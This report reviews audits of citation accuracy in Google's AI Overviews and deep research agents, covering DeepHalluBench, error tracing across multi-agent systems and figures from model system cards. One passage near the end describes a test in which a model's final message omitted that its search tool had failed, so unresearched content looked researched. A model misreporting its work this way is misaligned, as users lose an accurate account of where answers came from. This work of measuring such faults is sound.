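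### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. Two audits from 2026 checked these summaries against the pages they cite and reached very different findings.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages:

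| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The pages support the claim, directly or in broader terms | 89.0% |
| The pages do not address the claim | 7.0% |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The unsupported share is therefore 11.0%. Some of the claims in the second row may have had support that the team could not see, because it left out pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which Google often cites. Two annotators checked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98. Only 20 of the 100 were for claims that the model had marked as directly supported, though such claims make up 85% of the total. The annotators found one mistake in those 20, so the true unsupported rate could be several points higher.

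Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied health questions. They took 3,611 from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking criteria written by physicians, and entered them into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, which a classifier named HallOumi compared with the pages that each statement cited:

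| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited but not supported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual but without a citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Undecided, because a cited page was unavailable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

Of the cited statements that the classifier could decide, it judged 47.1% supported. The classifier was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67 supported, and the classifier agreed on 51 of those. It also accepted 3 of the 33 that people rejected. Its rates of correct decisions were therefore 51/67, or 76%, for supported statements and 30/33, or 91%, for unsupported ones. The correction formula described earlier then gives:

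(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected estimate is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 statements. The estimate excludes factual statements with no citation, so it is higher than citation recall. Counting those statements as unsupported and excluding undecided ones gives a recall of about 40%.

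The same product had an unsupported rate of 11% in one audit and about 43% in the other. One reason is that Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to the statement. Under the first method, a claim with the wrong link could still pass if another cited page supported it. The health questions were also longer and harder than typical searches, and half of the trending searches were about sport. The result depended on the judge too. Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, found 67% of statements supported in its own evaluation of AI Overviews.

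### Whether better citations mean truer answers

Agnoli's team had GPT-4.1 mark the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the content was false. The criteria named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of those made such a claim. An example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

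The share of an overview's statements that its sources supported had a correlation of only 0.01 with its accuracy score. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% earned by those with citations. The classifier's mistakes would weaken any real correlation, so a small one could still exist. For short, single questions, the share of supported statements had a correlation of 0.06 with accuracy and completeness combined.

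Rao and colleagues cite an older test of question answering, from 2023, that found a closer connection, with a correlation of 0.45 between the correctness of an answer and the support from its source. The difference might be partly because a short answer to one question depends more on one source than a health overview does.

A model might also write an answer from its parameters and then look for pages to cite, in which case the citations would indicate little about where the content came from. Agnoli and colleagues consider this possible but could not test it because they had no overviews written without retrieval. Rao's review mentions an experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were of this kind. A page can therefore support a sentence without having influenced it, and neither citation recall nor precision would detect this.

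### Comparisons with people

A fair comparison with human writers would apply the same checks to cited answers that people wrote to the same questions, but none of these audits did this. The EBU acknowledges that news organisations make similar errors but gives no rate. Agnoli and colleagues compared only the quality of the sources in the overviews and in ordinary search results. The share of unmatched references before 2023 combines authors' mistakes with gaps in the databases, so it is not a human error rate either.

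Human results are available for some related tasks, mostly through Rao's review. In a 2024 test called CiteME, people and models read an excerpt from a paper and had to identify the work it cited. Human experts identified it 70% of the time, models alone 4% to 18%, and a model with search tools 35%. These models are old, and the task involves finding a source rather than judging whether it supports a sentence.

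A dead link alone is poor evidence that a model invented the address, because links in human writing also stop working. When researchers checked in 2014, over 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the material cited. Those links had years to decay, so the figures are not comparable with the rate of dead links in a model's new answer.

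People do not reliably catch invented references. In one survey that Rao's team cites, 87% of researchers said they always verified references from AI, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Zhao's team estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references in papers submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and estimates that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions, even though editors and reviewers had another chance to remove them.

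## How errors arise and spread in multi-step research agents

A deep research agent reads and writes many times before it produces a report, so a mistake in an early note can reach the final text. In the most detailed audit of such agents, six systems fabricated or misattributed 22% to 32% of their claims, on requests chosen because they provoke errors. There is less evidence on how errors spread. In three open-source systems, between zero and 47% of citation errors, depending on the system, came from an agent other than the one that finished the report.

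### The research loop

Zhan and colleagues describe a research agent's work as a loop of planning, searching and summarising. The agent breaks the request into steps and writes search queries, and a search engine separate from the model returns pages. The agent turns the pages into notes, uses the notes to plan its next step, and writes the report after several rounds. By then its context window may hold the notes but not the original pages.

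Suppose a user asks about electric buses in the Arden that published the budget table, and names the region to avoid confusion with the other Arden. An error could develop like this:

1. **Plan:** The agent searches for "Arden electric buses" and leaves out the region.
2. **Search:** The results include the budget table for 36 buses and the news story about the other Arden, which has bought 12.
3. **Summarise:** The agent notes, "Arden has bought 12 of its 36 buses."
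4. **Plan again:** It searches for the delivery date of "the remaining 24 buses".
5. **Write:** The report states, "Arden has bought 12 of its 36 electric buses and is waiting for the other 24," and cites the budget table.

The false statement first appears in step 3, but the careless query in step 1 made it more likely, and the agent treats it as fact in step 4. A checker would have to compare the finished sentence with the original pages to catch the error, because the sentence matches the agent's notes.

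The search step can also bring in false material. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote documents in support of false conclusions and gave them to two open-source agents and Gemini Deep Research. Models that checked these documents on their own consistently identified them as misleading, but the agents could still endorse the false conclusions in their reports. Checks before and after the research made this less common but did not stop it.

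Accurate pages can also cause errors if they cover the wrong period. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research tasks, describes agents that used current web data when the request set an earlier cutoff date. The problem was most noticeable with the model Hy4 Preview.

### What DeepHalluBench measures

Most benchmarks for research agents score only the finished report. Zhan's team built DeepHalluBench to check the intermediate steps as well. They reconstructed each agent's work from what its website displayed, then split the request into separate conditions, the plans into actions, and the notes and report into claims. They sort failures into four categories:

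- **Grounding** covers claims that the sources do not support. Score = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims.
- **Noise** covers relevant material that the agent found but did not use. Score = penalty for the ignored material / largest possible penalty.
- **Intent** covers plans that depart from the request. Score = (off-task actions / all actions) + (neglected conditions / all conditions).
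- **Propagation** covers actions that rest on an earlier hallucination. Score = such actions / all actions.

To calculate the noise score, a program groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. The penalty for each group the agent ignores is the group's size times the number of less relevant groups the agent used, divided by the ignored group's rank. Suppose an agent finds four groups containing 3, 1, 2 and 1 passages, in order of relevance, and uses only the second and fourth. The penalty is 3 × 2 / 1 for the first group and 2 × 1 / 3 for the third, or 6.67 in total. The largest possible penalty for ignoring two groups is 7, when they are the top two, so the noise score is 6.67/7, or 0.95.

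Only the grounding score measures hallucination in the usual sense. An agent could have a high noise score and write nothing false, because the score measures what the agent left unused. The intent score adds two shares with different denominators, so reporting them separately is clearer.

The team started with 322 requests from three existing benchmarks. They ran two open-source agents on all of them and kept the 75 with the highest average scores across the four categories, 25 from each benchmark. They then added 25 unanswerable questions, each made by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable one. Someone spent about 30 minutes confirming that each one had no answer.

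The results for the six agents were:

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Both | Neglected conditions | Off-task actions | Actions built on a hallucination | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.39 |
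| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.10 |

Four of the agents had nearly the same share of unsupported claims, about 22%, but the mix of fabricated and misattributed claims differed. OpenAI's agent fabricated about twice as many claims as it misattributed, while Perplexity's misattributed more than it fabricated. Salesforce's open-source agent had one of the lowest fabrication rates and by far the highest misattribution rate, so citing the right pages would fix many of its errors.

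The team selected requests on which other agents had done badly, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They also cover both the agents' working notes and the finished reports, and some errors in the notes never reach the reader.

### How reliable the DeepHalluBench rates are

The claim checker uses a small entailment model for easy cases and an LLM judge for the rest. It was right on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a test based on Wikipedia, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, a test based on scientific abstracts. If it were equally accurate on sound and unsound claims, the correction formula given earlier would turn a measured rate of 22% into a true rate of 19% at its FEVER accuracy and 12% at its SciFact-Open accuracy. However, the judge is instructed to accept ambiguous claims, which would make the measured rate too low.

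No standard test exists for the other parts of the method, so two annotators checked 20 research runs containing about 8,800 actions and claims. They agreed well before discussion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team used the annotators' corrections to rewrite the evaluator's prompts over three rounds, and the share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71% to 46% and then to about 4%. The final figure is probably optimistic, because the rounds appear to have used the same 20 runs, and prompts tuned on one set of runs tend to work less well on others.

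Half of the benchmark consists of questions with a short answer, or with none. Each agent tried them twice, and the team counted a question as correct if either attempt was right:

| Agent | Answerable questions correct (25) | Unanswerable questions rejected (25) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Gemini | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

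On a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, Salesforce's agent had the best overall score, 40%, but got none of the answerable ones right. For 80% of all the questions, it replied that there was no answer. Gemini's agent never rejected an unanswerable question. No agent was good at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, though the answerable ones came from a benchmark designed to make answers very hard to find by searching.

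### Whether early errors cause later ones

Zhan and colleagues report a propagation score between 0.2% and 1.8%, and they call propagation relatively rare when they present the results. In their conclusions, however, they stress propagation and describe a "domino effect".

Part of the gap comes from the denominator, because a small share of actions can affect a large share of reports. The runs the annotators checked contained about 155 actions each. If the benchmark runs were similar, a score of 0.2% to 1.8% would mean 0.3 to 2.7 affected actions per run. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tested eight models on 100 frontier research tasks, recorded a "cascade" in 14 to 36 of the tasks, depending on the model.

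The propagation score also leaves out false claims that lead to other false claims. A later analysis by Zhan's team includes them by linking two hallucinations if the second follows logically from the first, or if an action relies on a hallucinated claim, and tracing each chain back to its source. It covers only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the other agents' websites show too little of their work. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the source errors fell in the first third of the run.

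The two results are compatible, since one counts actions and the other mostly concerns claims. However, the later analysis does not show that propagation is common, because it reports when chains start but not what share of all hallucinations belong to one. Many chains would also start early by chance. If errors were spread evenly over a run and the links joined random pairs of them, the earlier error of each pair would fall in the first third of the run 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. Nor does a logical link between two claims prove that one caused the other, since an agent could misread the same page twice and produce two matching errors.

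The team also asked a language model to find the earliest error that caused each wrong short answer. For most agents, the model usually chose a fabricated claim in the notes. That is plausible, but nobody corrected the claim and reran the agent to see whether the answer improved. An improvement would be much stronger evidence that the error had spread from the notes to the answer.

Heavy reliance on early findings may matter as much. All six agents used less of what they found later, even when it was more relevant. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents settle on a view too soon. In the Arden case, an agent that had already noted 12 purchased buses might pay little attention to a later page showing that the buses belong to another town.

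The researchers also conclude that agents prefer repeated information. Among the most relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 84% of small groups and 74% of large ones. The scoring could explain this difference, however, because a group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it. If agents had a 10% chance of using each passage, they would ignore 90% of single passages and 73% of groups of three, even without a preference for repetition.

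Better models might not remove these patterns. When the team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and ran 20 of the requests, the share of propagated errors in the last part of the run hardly changed (43.4% and 42.7%), and neither did the preference for early material. The comparison covers only where errors occur, so GPT-5 could still have made fewer of them.

### Unsupported synthesis and drift from the task

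*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found opposite weaknesses in two research systems. Each system wrote 100 reports, and GPT-5 read the record of the work and marked three kinds of fault. The first, unsupported synthesis, is material with little basis in what the agent retrieved, often written because a required section had no evidence. The second, drift, is losing sight of the user's instructions as the agent's context fills up. The third is ignoring contradictions between sources or relying too much on one of them.

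| Fault | Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, using Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported synthesis | 25 reports | 80 reports |
| Drift from the task | 51 reports | 7 reports |
| Ignored contradictions or biased sourcing | 10 reports | 23 reports |
| None of these | 44 reports | 13 reports |

These are shares of reports, so they cannot be compared with the shares of claims in DeepHalluBench.

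The table also cannot show whether the system or the model caused the difference, because Yu's team tested only two of the four possible combinations of system and model. Step-3.5-Flash might invent material in any system, or Step Deep Research might lead any model to fill every section. Running each system with both models would separate the two effects. GPT-5 also judged reports it had written itself, which may have favoured Open Deep Research.

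In another part of the study, Yu and colleagues ran two models in the same search system, with the same two tools, on questions that needed a specific answer. On one set of 100 questions, the choice of model alone made a large difference. GPT-5 mini stopped before it had enough evidence 75 times, while MiroThinker-30B did so once. On a harder set, the main fault of both models was poor search queries.

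Yu's team also suggests that faults compound in Step Deep Research, because 18 of the 23 reports with ignored contradictions also contained unsupported synthesis. But 80% of all the system's reports contained unsupported synthesis, so chance would produce about 18. The overlap is more notable in Open Deep Research, where nine of the ten reports with ignored contradictions also had unsupported synthesis, compared with 25% of its reports overall. Even there, a difficult task could have caused both faults without one leading to the other.

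### Tracing an error to the agent that introduced it

Many research systems consist of several agents, often running on different models. Searchers summarise pages, researchers write notes from those summaries, and an orchestrator coordinates the work and usually assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find which agent introduced an error and applies it to three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

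The method compares a sentence with what the agent received, whether or not that input was true. A judge, GPT-5 mini, looks for passages in the input that support the sentence and then makes up to four checks:

1. If the passages do not fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination.
2. If the sentence depends on passages that had no citation, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. If the passages had citations but the sentence has none, the error is uncited output.
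4. If the sentence has citations but lacks some that it needs, the error is insufficient citations.

The method traces an error in a finished report backwards, starting from a sentence that its cited sources do not support. It first runs the checks on the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent passes, the method checks the agent that supplied the supporting passages, and so on until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

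For one AI-Q report, the method traced a claim about the US Space Force back through three agents. A search summary stated that a new office would share its tracking data with NASA and other bodies, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated part of the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator then wrote that there were plans to put the data into shared databases, and kept the links. The researcher and the orchestrator had both represented their input faithfully.

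In another AI-Q report, a researcher agent invented commands for scheduling cloud computing capacity, including options that do not appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced them to a general remark about scheduled limits and kept the citation. The vaguer wording made the fabrication harder to notice.

Hirsch's team ran the systems on 20 tasks and checked up to ten sentences per agent on each. The next table compares how often each agent made a mistake with its share of the errors in finished reports. The mistakes include both hallucinations and citation errors.

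| System | Agent | Model | Sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Search summaries | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts the report | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
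| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Page summaries | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Page summaries | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |

Summaries of a single page were the most accurate. MS-Agent's had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%. AI-Q's search summaries, which combine up to three pages, had mistakes in 62.0%. This fits the idea that combining sources is harder than summarising one, but each system's summaries came from a different model, which could also explain the difference.

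In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in finished reports were attributed to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes less often than the researcher. One reason is that the orchestrator handles every sentence in the report, while much of what the researcher writes never reaches it. Another is that the tracing rule works backward from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the rule attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore probably overstates the share of errors that start with the orchestrator, and the 15% traced to earlier agents probably understates propagation.

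About 31% of AI-Q's final-report errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors. The share was about 11% for MS-Agent and 95% for TrajectoryKit, whose orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. Combining these shares with citation recall gives a rough hallucination rate for sentences that need a citation:

| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations as a share of errors | Estimated share of sentences hallucinated |
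|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent had half the citation recall of AI-Q but may have hallucinated less. Its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. Such citations are useless to a reader, but they do not make a sentence false. Ranking the two systems by citation recall alone could therefore mislead someone mainly worried about invented content.

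Hirsch and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to the models. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, hallucinated at every stage, while the orchestrators in the other two systems, which use the strongest models, made mainly citation errors. They acknowledge that they did not test this by changing the models within one system, so the agents' different roles could also contribute.

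The labels are only moderately reliable. Human annotators labelled 50 AI-Q sentences, and the automatic method gave the same label for 76% of them. It also selected the same supporting sentences as the annotators in 75% of relevant cases; a wrong selection sends the trace to the wrong agent. Some claims labelled as hallucinations may also be accurate. In one case, the orchestrator added details that no other agent had supplied about a Japanese food safety study, and the study did discuss some of them.

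### Two changes to AI-Q

Based on these findings, Hirsch's team tested two simple repairs, each separately on 50 tasks. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original search extracts, so that the orchestrator read text from single pages. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt to not use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
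| Original | 64.5% (± 3.9) | 87.6% (± 3.0) |
| Search extracts instead of notes | 69.7% (± 4.1) | 94.1% (± 2.0) |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% (± 3.2) | 91.0% (± 2.3) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points without lowering the reports' quality scores. The gain could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would be between five and six points if the samples were independent. All versions answered the same 50 questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a firmer result.

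The instruction seems to have reduced citation errors but not hallucinations. The orchestrator made fewer mistakes overall after the change, with citation errors falling from 70% to 60% of the total and hallucinations rising from 30% to 40%. Applying those shares to the recall figures gives about nine orchestrator hallucinations per 100 sentences both before and after. Removing the notes might do more, because it removes the agent that made the most mistakes, but the team did not trace errors for that version.

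### Newer models and developers' own tests

Recent models still make these kinds of errors. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, individual models fabricated methods or citations in 14 to 66 of 100 tasks and hallucinated results in 3 to 36. *LifeSearch* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes stopped to ask the user a question. No user was there to reply, so the run could end without a report, which fails the task but is arguably better than guessing what the user meant. Fluent reports also left out names, figures and dates that the request had specified.

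OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool does not work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An answer that omits the failed search looks researched, although its content can come only from the model's parameters. The ratio alone does not show how common the problem is, since rates of 50% and 5% would give the same ratio as rates of 1% and 0.1%.

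OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI selected these conversations because they were error-prone, so the result is weak evidence about long research reports. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

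Error rates are lower in ordinary use than in stress tests. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5 with reasoning were incorrect in typical ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. At least one major incorrect claim appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 22.0% of o3's. The responses contained only seven or eight correct claims on average, far fewer than a research report, and the test measured factuality rather than faithfulness, which DeepHalluBench measures.
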